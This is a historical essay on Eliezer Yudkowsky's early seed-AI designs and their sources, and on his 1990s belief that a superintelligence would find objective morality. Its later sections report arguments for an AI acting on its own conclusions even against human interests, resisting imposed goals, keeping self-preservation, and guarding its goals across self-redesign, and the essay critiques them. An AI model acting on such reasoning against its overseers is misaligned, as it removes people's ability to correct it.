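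Yudkowsky's best answer was that history contains no example of intelligence improving itself. Smarter people produced more culture and larger populations, but not better brains. Past growth is therefore poor evidence about growth once intelligence can improve itself. Hanson replied that cultures choose what to teach the young, so they change themselves and are "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". Yudkowsky answered that there had been no big leaps since the last breakthrough because leaps are rare, which avoids the question. If culture does improve itself, history contains at least one example of such self-improvement, and it took thousands of years.

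Hanson also predicted that AIs would evolve, because some designs would spread more than others. Yudkowsky said a single AI that neither reproduces nor mutates at random isn't evolving in the technical sense. He planned to use evolution only for small processes inside the AI, and he expected that anyone with enough computing power to breed a thousand seed AIs could already run one that improved itself.

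Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on a blog in 2008. In the collected posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson still says that useful tools need "thousands of small insights".

### Mike Perry's program

Mike Perry had written another program that was supposed to improve itself, which the Extropians discussed in September 1999. Hal Finney described it to the list, and Yudkowsky, who called it the "doctor-patient" and then "Docpat", explained why it had not kept improving. Like Eurisko, it had a limited set of heuristics, which applied to a limited set of problems and could make a limited number of improvements. After making those, it might work faster, but it couldn't improve in any new way.

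He named three faults. Docpat was not scalable, because more speed only brought the same results sooner, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue played better on faster hardware. It was also not general enough, and it was circular, because the part being improved and the part improving it were too similar and both too simple. He applied the last criticism to Eurisko too, two months after telling O'Regan that Eurisko had escaped circularity. Both statements can be true if Eurisko avoided the problem for a while and then ran into it, but the second makes the program a less encouraging example. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the whole AI work on one of its modules at a time, so that the improver would always be much richer than the part it was improving.

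Yudkowsky knew Docpat only from Finney's short description, and the program may have failed for some other reason. Still, his explanation is sensible and fits Eurisko well. It also brings him closer to Lenat than he admitted. Both men thought that these programs stopped making discoveries because they had too little to draw on. Lenat wanted to add facts about the world, while Yudkowsky wanted richer mental machinery, with "lots of special-purpose code".

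### Who originated seed AI?

On 26 November 1999, Yudkowsky told the list that he was "the person who invented the term" seed AI. List member Rob Harris had seen a discussion of "Seed AI" on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and had taken it to mean artificial life. Yudkowsky replied that he had published the term before then, and that other people might have reinvented it with a different meaning. In the archive, his reply to Hanson of 10 September 1998 already uses "seed AI" in the sense he later defined, some six months before the discussion Harris remembered. Yudkowsky appears to have coined the term, though an earlier use could still turn up.

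Years later, readers of the forum LessWrong objected to a Wikipedia article that called Yudkowsky the originator of seed AI theory. One quoted Good's paragraph from 1965. Another pointed to Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, in which people build a machine that can build a machine smarter than itself, and researchers send the "seeds" of artificial minds into space. *Ventus* came out in 2000, two years after *Coding a Transhuman AI*, so it can't have been a source. Good described machines that design better machines before Yudkowsky did, but his paragraph doesn't mention a program that rewrites its own code.

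A stronger candidate is the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, proposed evolving programs by variation and selection, then applying the same method to the programs that do the varying. Repeating this at higher levels would let the system learn how to learn, and then get better at that. Like Yudkowsky's design of eleven years later, the system would start with little ability and improve its own means of improvement. But it relied on trial and error, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an AI that understood its code and changed it on purpose. Schmidhuber had much of the idea first, but no known document shows that Yudkowsky had heard of the thesis.

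Yudkowsky openly acknowledged Eurisko's influence. He took from Lenat the principle that a program can improve its own rules. He extended this from rules to the AI's entire source code, and combined it with the idea of runaway growth that he had found in Vinge.

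## Hofstadter and cognitive science in the AI designs

A program that rewrites its own code needs a way to understand that code, which Eurisko didn't have. Yudkowsky looked for one in the work of people who had tried to explain or imitate human thought, above all the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the vision researcher David Marr. He put what he found into *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 1998 and was still revising it in 2002.

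### *Gödel, Escher, Bach*

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter tried to explain how a mind can arise from parts that have no mind. In an early example, a puzzle about strings of letters, the player starts with MI and tries to reach MU using four rules: add U to a string that ends in I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, and delete UU. A simple program could apply these rules forever. A person eventually gets tired of it and starts thinking about the rules. MU turns out to be impossible to reach, because the number of I's starts at one and the rules can only double it or reduce it by three, so it can never become zero. Hofstadter called the shift from applying the rules to thinking about them "jumping out of the system", and he thought the ability to make it was a basic part of intelligence.

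Hofstadter's word for lacking this ability is "sphexishness", after the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to look around. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again. It will do this dozens of times. Yudkowsky credits the word to Hofstadter in *Singularity Fun Theory*, where he treats boredom as what a mind feels when it perceives its own sphexishness. A mind that could inspect all its own workings would find the smallest steps predictable, so it might get bored with everything. Yudkowsky's remedy was to design the mind so that predictable low-level steps don't count towards boredom, just as people aren't bored by the repetitive signal processing in their visual cortex.

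Yudkowsky made jumping out of the system a requirement for the AI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he considered an AI that meets the sentence "This sentence is false". He expected a well-designed AI to go round the loop a few times, notice that its thoughts were repeating, and start thinking about the repetition, rather than scream and collapse like a machine in bad television. The AI might then prove that the loop never ends, much as a person proves that nobody can reach MU.

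Hofstadter's larger influence was on how Yudkowsky thought about symbols. Most AI programmers of the time typed in a symbol such as "hamburger" and gave it meaning by linking it to other symbols. Yudkowsky pointed out that if someone replaced all the names in such a network with random codes, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant a hamburger or a chair. His approach was to ask what a symbol is made of, and he wrote that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* presents this approach "most beautifully". In Hofstadter's account, a symbol in the brain is a large pattern of activity that emerges from many small signals, as the behaviour of an ant colony emerges from the ants.

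### How Copycat solves an analogy

Hofstadter and his student Melanie Mitchell tried out some of these ideas in Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, most people say ijk should change to ijl.

Copycat has three main parts, which Rising (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, describes. The "slipnet" is a network of concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost" and "group", which become more or less active during a run. The "workspace" contains the strings and any structure the program has built on them. The "coderack" holds a queue of "codelets", small pieces of code that each do one small job. Copycat picks codelets at random, with a preference for urgent ones, so no central procedure decides what happens next and two runs on the same problem can differ. A successful run might go like this:

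1. One codelet compares b with c, finds that c comes next in the alphabet, and proposes a "successor" link. Another reads from right to left and proposes a "predecessor" link between the same letters. The links are incompatible, so they compete, and the stronger one usually wins.
2. Suppose the successor link wins. The concept "successor" becomes more active, which adds codelets that look for more successors. They link a with b, i with j, and j with k.
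3. Other codelets join the linked letters into groups, so that abc and ijk each become one run of consecutive letters.
4. A codelet compares abc with abd and describes the change. It could be "replace c with d", "replace the rightmost letter with d" or "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". Copycat tends to choose the last, because it favours more abstract concepts.
5. Codelets match a with i, since both are leftmost, and c with k, since both are rightmost.
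6. Copycat applies the rule to ijk. The rightmost letter is k and its successor is l, so the answer is ijl.

If Copycat had settled on another description in step 4, it could have answered ijd, or left ijk unchanged. The program also keeps a "temperature", which is high while the structures conflict and falls as they begin to fit together. As the temperature falls, the program makes its choices less randomly.

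Harder problems require the program to swap one concept for a related one, which Hofstadter and Mitchell called slippage. The letters of kji run backwards, so "successor" can slip to "predecessor", which gives kjh. In iijjkk, "letter" can slip to "group", which gives iijjll.

Yudkowsky knew Copycat by September 1998, when he told Hanson its lesson was that analogies consist of smaller features, such as bonds and groups, and that the links between high-level features determine how well the whole fits together. In 2002 he still called it the best existing AI program for analogies, but he also pointed out that its programmers had supplied all its concepts and that it never learned new ones. He didn't fault Hofstadter and Mitchell for this, since they weren't studying how concepts form, but a seed AI would have to form its own.

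### The design of 1998

The contents list that Yudkowsky posted with *Coding a Transhuman AI* names the main parts of the design: "domdules" (short for domain modules), a world-model that integrated them, symbols, memory, and awareness of its own reasoning. According to another heading, the AI had to represent any subject, notice things about it, understand it, and invent something new in it.

A year later a list member, Matt Gingell, told Yudkowsky that modules of specialised knowledge around a central world-model were just classical AI. Yudkowsky replied that the domdules held "codelets", not knowledge, and that their domains were things like causality and similarity, not cars or the French Revolution. He added that there was no central world-model, and that the term was a way of looking at everything the domdules contained and how it was all connected.

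Yudkowsky very probably took the unusual word "codelet" from Copycat, since he had already summarised Copycat for the list. His codelets belonged to permanent modules, whereas Copycat's wait in a single queue.

The closest source for the world-model is HEARSAY II, a speech-recognition program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Its modules specialised in units such as syllables, words and phrases, and they all read from and wrote on a shared "blackboard". If the sound of a word was unclear, the module for phrases could suggest a word that fit the sentence. Yudkowsky summarised the lesson as using many little procedures, "invoked by global data and modifying global data". Hofstadter had acknowledged HEARSAY II as an inspiration for his group's programs, so Yudkowsky may have learned of it from him. In 2002 Yudkowsky was still using the word "blackboard" for the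 place where the AI's thoughts would meet.

Yudkowsky took the idea of a domdule from Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr described how the brain might get from a pattern of light to solid objects. It first finds edges and other local changes in brightness. From these it works out the distance and slope of each visible surface relative to the viewer, and from that it builds a three-dimensional model of the objects. Marr called the middle stage a 2½-D sketch, because it includes depth but not the hidden sides of things. Yudkowsky used "2½-D" more loosely, for all the layers between the image and the finished model. In June 1999 he gave Marr "major kudos for pre-inventing the concept of domdules", and added that an AI needed 2½-D code.

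Marr had a well-defined problem, since physics describes how the light reaching the eye depends on the shapes of objects. But nobody can say what the equivalents of edges and surfaces would be for a causality domdule, or how to tell whether it had found the right ones. Marr's success with vision is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for causality or similarity.

The idea that the mind is a set of specialised parts was common by 1998. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that the senses and language have their own modules but general reasoning does not. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides went further and expected specialised mechanisms throughout the mind. Yudkowsky's domdules for causality and similarity are closer to their view, and in 2002 he based his whole account of intelligence on their work.

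| Part of the design | Closest source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domdules | Marr's theory of vision | Yudkowsky credits Marr in 1999 |
| Codelets | Copycat | The unusual word, and his 1998 summary of the program |
| Shared world-model | HEARSAY II, perhaps through Hofstadter | His 1998 summary, and "blackboard" in 2002 |
| Symbols made of smaller parts | *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | He credits the book in 2002 |
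| Rules that improve rules | Eurisko | He credits the program in 1998 |
| A sense for program code | None known | He explains it by analogy with the visual cortex |

Gingell found the idea of independent basic domains interesting, but he thought the hard part was coordinating them, and he saw "a lot of hand waving" there. He asked for a short statement of the theory and how it differed from existing work. He also urged Yudkowsky to try an experiment, because many of his own great ideas had turned out to be wrong once he made them precise enough to program. He thought that if a small team got no positive result in a year or so, it was probably time to reconsider.

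### Minsky's *Society of Mind*

Yudkowsky's design also resembles one by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described a mind made of many "agents", each too simple to think. To build a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on one called Add, which calls on others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky and Yudkowsky both believed that no single principle explains intelligence and that the organisation of the parts matters most.

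No document shows that Yudkowsky got this from Minsky. In the 1998 message, he illustrates the big insights of AI with HEARSAY II, Marr, neural networks, Copycat and Eurisko, but nothing of Minsky's. The main text of his 2002 paper cites dozens of psychologists, neuroscientists and programmers when discussing the mind's parts, but not Minsky. It does criticise "frames", a way of organising knowledge that Minsky introduced in 1974, so Yudkowsky knew of at least one of his ideas. Minsky was also well known among the Extropians, and Yudkowsky could easily have picked up the main idea of *The Society of Mind* without reading the book. He could also have got it from Hofstadter, who had been writing about minds made of mindless parts since the 1970s.

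### A sense for program code

The codic cortex was the most distinctive part of the design. Six days after releasing the 2000 version, Yudkowsky explained how this cortex would work. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) addressed readers who wondered whether Deep Blue had a chess cortex.

A human programmer reads a program for noughts and crosses line by line, works out what each line does, and builds an argument that it plays the game. In larger programs, the programmer loses track of the code and thinks instead about what it is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would perceive that a line fails to check for missing data as directly as people perceive the edge of a knife. One method Yudkowsky suggested was to run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a rough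 picture of its behaviour.

The codic cortex would let the AI notice that a program was modular before deciding whether that was useful, just as a person notices that a knife is sharp before thinking about what to cut. It would not write programs or decide what they were for. Deep Blue had no chess cortex, because it examined each position separately and, as far as Yudkowsky knew, would never notice a pattern that recurred across millions of them. The world champion Garry Kasparov had no chess cortex either, but he had a visual cortex and very powerful concepts about what he saw.

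Yudkowsky expected that combining both kinds of mind would be extremely powerful. He had imagined a Kasparov who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and "blink out for a fraction of a second" while a million moves went by automatically. In programming, the combination would join human understanding with a machine's speed and accuracy. This expectation was one of his main reasons for thinking an AI wouldn't stay at the human level for long.

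### From domdules to levels

*Coding a Transhuman AI* had grown to 343 kilobytes by September 1999, but version 2.0a, in May 2000, was only about 180. Yudkowsky had rewritten it, and he now wrote about "sensory modalities" instead of domdules. He thought the new theory might make a seed AI much cheaper to build. He dropped his earlier plan, which had relied on volunteers around the world and a new industry, in favor of a private research team.

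The new version arranged the mind in layers. By May 2001 Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians that intelligence is built from thoughts, thoughts from concepts, concepts from sensory modalities, and modalities from code. When someone objected that this was too static, he replied that each of the four layers above the code had its own kind of behaviour. He answered "No" to the question of whether the design was symbolic AI or connectionist AI, which uses neural networks, and called the choice a false dichotomy. That month he published the theory separately as *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

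*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* is the fullest version. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2002 for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, which was published in 2007. He names five levels and introduces them by asking the reader to picture a triangular light bulb.

| Level | What it consists of | In the light bulb example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Source code and data, or neurons in a human | The machinery underneath |
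| Sensory modalities | Layers that detect features, wired in from the start | The visual system that holds the image |
| Concepts | Patterns learned from experience | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
| Thoughts | Concepts combined for one occasion | "Triangular light bulb" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts | Working out how to make such a bulb |

Yudkowsky first saw a pyramid made of glass. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so his mind had apparently replaced the triangle with a related solid shape, which is the kind of slippage that Copycat performs. Then he noticed that a glass pyramid would have sharp edges, and the edges became smooth. All this took less than a second. Borrowing a term from Hofstadter, he wrote that his mind must have found or created a "knob" for the sharpness of edges, and that finding or creating the knob was more interesting than turning it. He offered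 the example as an illustration, not evidence, since people can't observe most of what happens in their own minds.

The modality has to work in both directions to produce such an image. Marr's layers go from an image to its features, and Yudkowsky proposed that each layer can also run in reverse, so that the concept "red" can turn an imagined lemon red without erasing its shape and texture. The brain has many nerve fibres running from the visual cortex back towards the eye, and the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn had already suggested that feedback connections between visual areas help to produce mental images. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for these fibres, and that his theory required this reversal while theirs only allowed it.

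Yudkowsky thought the worst mistake in AI was to leave out the lower levels. He imagined researchers who don't know how a computer adds trying to build an expert system for arithmetic by entering facts such as "two and two make four". For 32-bit numbers, they would need eighteen billion billion entries. A processor adds such numbers with a few rules for combining bits. He believed projects to give computers common sense, fact by fact, were failing for a similar reason, though he admitted the comparison was somewhat unfair.

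The paper goes beyond Copycat by describing how an AI could learn a new concept. Copycat's ability to count letters was built in, but Yudkowsky wanted his AI to discover "five" from experience, in stages. By putting pegs in holes, it would learn that one peg can't fill two holes. It would then learn to match two groups with nothing left over, and finally to recognise any group that matches a remembered group of five. Copycat already used this kind of matching to make analogies. A concept built this way is easy to modify. For example, if the AI lets some of the remembered group go unmatched, "five" becomes "five or fewer".

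To teach the AI, programmers would give it a series of gates, each with several options, and it would have to pick the option with five objects. With two options at each gate, its chance of passing ten in a row by luck would be 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky noted that an AI that took the same time to process each object might learn to pick "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" and never form the concept of five.

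Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting which methods would work. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence, and he doubted that the brain forms concepts by training general-purpose neural networks. Whether or not he was right about the brain, engineers have since trained such networks to draw triangular light bulbs and write programs, using a few general methods and huge amounts of data, without designing a codic cortex by hand. Networks trained on images develop layers that detect edges first and more complex shapes later, which fits Marr's account and Yudkowsky's use of it. But they learn these layers from data, whereas he expected programmers to build most of them.

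### What was new and what was never built

Yudkowsky called the process that turned a sharp glass pyramid into a smooth one "holonic conflict resolution" and listed half a dozen existing terms for similar processes. He admitted that the process might be "wholly unoriginal on a feature-by-feature basis" and claimed only that nobody had used quite that combination of features. The same description fits the whole design. He inherited the shared workspace and the layers of features, and he adapted Copycat's codelets and slippages for a mind that would learn its own concepts.

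The idea of a sense for code was apparently new. Programmers already had tools that analysed code, but no earlier writer is known to have proposed giving an AI a counterpart of the visual cortex for processing code, with layers of features that the AI would use to form concepts.

Yudkowsky never built any part of the design. When O'Regan asked in June 1999 whether he had started, Yudkowsky said that the world first needed faster computers and a new kind of software, and that he was designing a programming language. In 2002 he still had no solution to forming symbols, which he had expected to be the hardest problem, but he described what a solution would have to do. The AI must store a concept in a form that lets it recognise examples, change mental images and combine the concept with others, and it must be able to learn the concept from experience with a reasonable amount of computing. Yudkowsky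 thought the fundamental challenge was meeting all these requirements at once. He suggested only a very simple method, which looks for clusters in a single feature such as colour, and he knew that it could never produce most concepts.

Yudkowsky wrote that a codic cortex, a sense for code, should perceive two programs for the Fibonacci numbers as the same piece of code, although one calls itself and the other uses a loop. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. Yudkowsky didn't need one, because he thought a sense that worked equally well on all possible code would be a sign of bad design. Human vision similarly works only on the kinds of scenes people actually encounter. A few programmers could have tested his idea on a few hundred ordinary programs, the kind of small experiment Gingell had recommended in 1999.

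## Moravec's machine successors and the belief that superintelligence would be moral

Yudkowsky's designs described how an AI might think, but in the 1990s he did not want its programmers to decide what it should value. He expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and then do it, even if that was bad for humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University had already argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's natural heirs, so his book is an obvious candidate for the source of this belief.

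### Moravec's heirs

Moravec's forecasts began with computing power. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he calculated in two ways that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. He thought the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years, and complained that AI researchers were using weaker machines than they had to. He also noted that intelligence had evolved separately in two major branches of the animal kingdom, which suggested it was easier to build than people assumed.

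*Mind Children* has a more careful estimate, based on the retina. From his work on robot vision, Moravec judged that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina at detecting edges and movement. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. He multiplied by 10,000, a factor between the two, to get 10^13 calculations a second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach this figure by 2010 and personal computers by 2030.

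Moravec also compared the progress of robots with the evolution of animals. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he likened factory machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He predicted that another thousandfold increase in computing power would bring robots level with reptiles, and that over the next half century they would come to learn like mammals. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected the reptile generation to serve people as "literal-minded slaves".

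In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared future intelligent machines to children rather than slaves. They would work for their human parents for a while, then leave to seek their fortunes as the parents faded away. He admitted that such machines threatened human existence. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he asked why anyone should rush to build them and answered that "we have very little choice" if human culture is to survive. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will sooner or later destroy a culture that stays small, while one that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting forever.

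### What Yudkowsky took over

The clearest borrowing is the name "Moravec Transfer" in CFAI's glossary, although the procedure it describes is not quite Moravec's. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans the outermost layer of the brain. A computer simulates that layer, and the patient presses a button to switch between the simulation and the living tissue. Once the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. In CFAI, tiny swimming robots replace one neuron at a time, which combines Moravec's idea with Drexler's nanotechnology. Others may have combined the two before Yudkowsky did. Uploading was a standard topic among the Extropians, and *Great Mambo Chicken*, which he grew up with, has a chapter about Moravec.

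Like Moravec, Yudkowsky dated the arrival of AI by asking when computers would match the brain. In his letter of November 1996, he put the brain at 10^17 operations a second, ten thousand times Moravec's estimate. Multiplying 10^14 synapses by a few hundred signals a second and a few operations per signal gives roughly that figure. A factor of ten thousand is about thirteen doublings, or twenty years at the rate in the letter, so with Moravec's estimate, Yudkowsky's date for infinite computing power would have been about 2005 instead of 2025.

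Yudkowsky (1999) used the 10^17 figure again in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. He wrote that his readers' computers had a hundred-millionth of the brain's power, and that IBM's planned Blue Gene machine would come within a factor of a hundred by 2005. At the rate he gave, one doubling every two years, computers would have matched the brain by about 2018. IBM announced Blue Gene in December 1999, so this passage must date from the 2000 update.

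The FAQ opens by asking about humanity's place in the cosmos, and answers that our role is "to become or create our successors". This resembles Moravec's view, but Samuel Butler had warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors, and by the 1990s the idea was common among transhumanists. Yudkowsky also came close to Moravec's argument that humanity has little choice. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he wrote that our species can't go on forever with minds at the human level, because sooner or later somebody will build something smarter or the universe will become unliveable. No document connects the two arguments, and their aims differ. Moravec wanted human culture to survive, if necessary without humans, while Yudkowsky wanted whatever was objectively right and thought a superintelligence would find it.

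Moravec can't be the source of that last belief. He never relied on the machines being good, and he expected them to outcompete people.

### Why Powers would be ethical

Yudkowsky at first assumed that ethical Powers would harm humans only if humans threatened them. He gave up this assumption in a September 1998 message, where he wrote that a good philosophy contradicts the person who holds it and doesn't conform to their wishes. This idea may have helped him give up a comforting belief, but it is a poor test of truth, because unwelcome conclusions can also be wrong.

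Yudkowsky's reasons for trusting a superintelligence's morality appear most clearly in his reply of 2 December 1998 to Paul Hughes, a list member who said he would put survival before logic. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that human goals are left over from the days of hunter-gatherer tribes and serve evolution's purposes, and that anyone who puts survival first is "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He believed that goals correspond to something real, much as what we see usually corresponds to physical objects. On this view, having the wrong goal is like hallucinating or believing that the sun and moon are the same size.

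If morality is a matter of fact, a mind that is better at discovering facts should be better at morality. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence would keep reasoned goals more reliably than imposed ones, because it would rebuild its own mind many times. An imposed goal lost in any one rebuilding would be gone permanently, but a goal with reasons behind it could be worked out again each time. He mocked people who expected their future selves to enjoy chocolate, calling them "futurian chocolateers".

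The argument leaves out the fact that the AI does the rebuilding itself. An AI that wants to make people happy has a reason to keep that goal when it designs its next version, because a version without it would make fewer people happy. A careful AI would therefore keep the goal even without a deeper justification for it.

### The interim argument

Another list member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked for the "tight logic chain" that Yudkowsky claimed led to the Singularity, and on 3 December Yudkowsky (1998) supplied it. He wrote it as three steps, which are easier to check if they are divided further:

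1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either every goal has zero value, or at least one goal has some other value.
3. If every goal has zero value, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility can't affect a decision. You can therefore act as if some goal has value, although you don't know which.
4. Superintelligence is the best way to find out which goals have value.
5. A superintelligence will try to find the correct values and act on them.
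6. So creating a superintelligence is worthwhile.

The argument depended on two assumptions, which he called Externalism. The first was that moral questions have answers that are the same for every observer and don't depend on anyone's opinion. The second was that nobody yet knows those answers.

Step 1 is harder to take than it looks. A mind with no goals has no reason to go on to step 2. Yudkowsky started with at least one goal, which was to find the right answer.

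Step 3 is the cleverest part, and it works. Suppose there is a probability *p* that something has value, in which case one option is worth 10 units and another is worth 4. If nothing has value, both are worth zero. The first option's expected value is higher by 6*p*, which is positive whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.001, so the step fails only for somebody who is completely certain that nothing matters. The philosopher Jacob Ross defended a similar argument in 2006.

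Step 2 is flawed because it leaves out the possibility that things matter only because somebody cares about them. If so, human survival has value because people want to survive, and this possibility doesn't cancel out of the calculation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an objective good exists and a 90 per cent chance that only people's own values count. In the first case, building a superintelligence gains 100 units. In the second, it is equally likely to change nothing or to kill everyone, a loss of 100 units. The expected result is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50, or a loss of 35. With the two probabilities reversed, it is a gain of 85, so the decision depends on the probabilities that Yudkowsky thought he could ignore.

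Yudkowsky answered that if there was no objective morality, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if there was one. Dubrovsky replied that a person could still be in the wrong under a morality that varied between observers. Even if Yudkowsky's answer worked for him, it gave nobody else a reason to accept the risk.

Step 4 seems reasonable if moral facts are like physical ones. Yudkowsky later gave the best argument against it in *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008). A program that searches for something needs a way to recognise it. If its programmers know nothing about morality, they can't write a program that looks for it, or a program that would write one. A scientist who doubts every theory still has some idea of what would count as evidence. In 1999, Yudkowsky had left himself no such starting point, because he distrusted everything evolution had put into his head, including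 whatever he would have used to recognise a moral truth.

Nick Bostrom attacked step 5 within days. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but said it might not act accordingly, since some very intelligent humans were wicked. He proposed building strong moral drives into superintelligences, along with a high value on human survival. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the programmers defined "human" too rigidly, he argued, people might live for billions of years, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and scream until their minds gave out. He estimated a 1 per cent chance that imposed goals would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

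His example is a good illustration of how badly a well-meant goal can turn out if its definition is slightly wrong. But it doesn't favour his alternative, which was to program the AI to seek "*correct* answers", because somebody has to define "correct" too, and an error there could be just as disastrous.

I. J. Good suggested something like step 4 long before Yudkowsky. According to lukeprog, Good observed in 1982 that philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, and that one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it. Good offered this as an option that nobody could rule out, and there is no sign that Yudkowsky knew of it. The way Yudkowsky combined this idea with the cancelling of zero-value possibilities was apparently new, though the cancelling is the same kind of argument as Pascal's wager.

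Yudkowsky reached the conclusion before he formulated the argument. He had been calling the Singularity the "Interim Meaning of Life" since November 1996, and he told Hughes that his case had been "merely" rational for quite some time before he reduced it to logic. In January 1999 he explained that people should pursue the interim meaning until somebody discovered the external one, which for all anyone knew might be "some kind of exotic knot of energy".

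### An AI that starts with nothing

In February 1999 Yudkowsky applied the argument to a machine. An AI with no goals would consider the possibilities that something matters and that nothing does. The second possibility would cancel out, so the AI would act as if some unknown goal G had value. If it knew that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, it would have a reason to think about G.

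This still requires the programmers to supply the rule, and the rule isn't true of every goal. If G were "use as little energy as possible", a long investigation of G would be a mistake. Yudkowsky expected the AI to reason its way to its own values even if somebody had told it to make humans happy. The two sets of values might then conflict, and he worried that this would drive the AI insane. In another message that month, he called goals "entirely unnecessary" as separate parts of a mind.

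Bostrom suggested a compromise in which programmers would give the AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and let it change its values once it was intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes. If there was an objective morality, he argued, the AI would discover it anyway. Yudkowsky had called such initial goals immoral eleven weeks earlier, but he replied that "as a rational outcome of the debate" he would be happy with the compromise, though a lot happier without the initial goals.

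### The dispute with den Otter

In September 1999 Yudkowsky was still an Externalist. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list on the 9th that he wanted to serve the ultimate good and hoped it would turn out to be endless growth for every human being, which he called the Apotheosis. Nine days later he was arguing with den Otter, a list member who wanted to become immortal and godlike by uploading himself gradually. Den Otter opposed building an AI because it would probably see him as "a worthless bug".

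Den Otter held that people pursue every goal for the satisfaction it brings, so a rational being should collect as much satisfaction as possible, which requires staying alive. Den Otter argued that a superintelligence would also have to keep its instinct for self-preservation. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needs to exist to do things, but not that survival had to be its main purpose. He gave the example of an AI that might want to "Survive long enough to upload den Otter, then commit suicide".

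Yudkowsky then argued that if some goals are irrational for any superintelligence, perhaps only one is fully rational, and all superintelligences will arrive at it. That view is close to Externalism, which den Otter rejected. But if no goal is more rational than another, programmers can give an AI any goal they like. Yudkowsky suggested building one that wants to make den Otter and everyone else on the planet happy. He argued that this would be easier than uploading, which he didn't think was practical in time, and that many more people would support it.

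Yudkowsky also denied that satisfaction was his goal. He asked den Otter to imagine a neurosurgeon rewiring his brain to make him blissfully happy as a slave. Den Otter would get far more satisfaction from this than he gets from ice cream, but he wouldn't choose the operation. What people want now is therefore not simply whatever will satisfy them later.

Yudkowsky didn't believe that anyone could build a servant AI, but he reasoned that if he was wrong about objective morality, designers could choose an AI's goals. One obvious choice was an AI that was good to everybody, and he began designing one a year later.

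### Dating the change of mind

*The Singularitarian Principles* states the change most directly. Yudkowsky recalls having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical (probably true)", and that this would take the form of kindness and love, which he now marks as unknown. He adds that matters have become more complicated "with the invention of Friendly AI". If there is no ultimate good, he would choose the Apotheosis.

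The remark about Friendly AI probably dates from the revision of April 2001, since Yudkowsky didn't start his paper on Friendly AI until September 2000. The description of the Apotheosis just before the remark is older, because *Dreams of Transcendence* quotes it almost word for word from an unpublished work.

That month is the best estimate of when Yudkowsky turned to designing goals. The change was complete by June 2001, when, in the abstract of CFAI, he treated whether a mind will be "helpful or hostile" as something that depends on its makers.

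Yudkowsky hadn't given up objective morality, however. The *Principles* still contained the words "probably true" in April 2001. In June 2002, when someone asked why Friendliness should respect what individuals want, he answered that people may legitimately disagree about the value of life, truth and joy, "absent an objective morality", and added that Friendliness could handle an objective morality as well. He had begun to design goals while he still thought the AI might discover better ones, roughly as Bostrom had proposed in February 1999.

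### How he remembered it in 2008

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his early mistakes, in which he refers to his younger selves by year. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he traces his belief that a superintelligence would be moral to his reaction against his parents, who told him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who said such things didn't understand intelligence. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as a sign of the same misunderstanding, reasoning that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee.

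Yudkowsky had given nearly the same explanation in December 2004, when he told his own mailing list that he had set himself up for the mistake by defending intelligence against his parents and "a number of annoying other people". Both accounts, from 2004 and 2008, come years after the event. In his messages of December 1998, he instead cited his distrust of evolved goals and compared morality to eyesight. The explanations are compatible, because the later one concerns why the belief appealed to him and the earlier one how he defended it.

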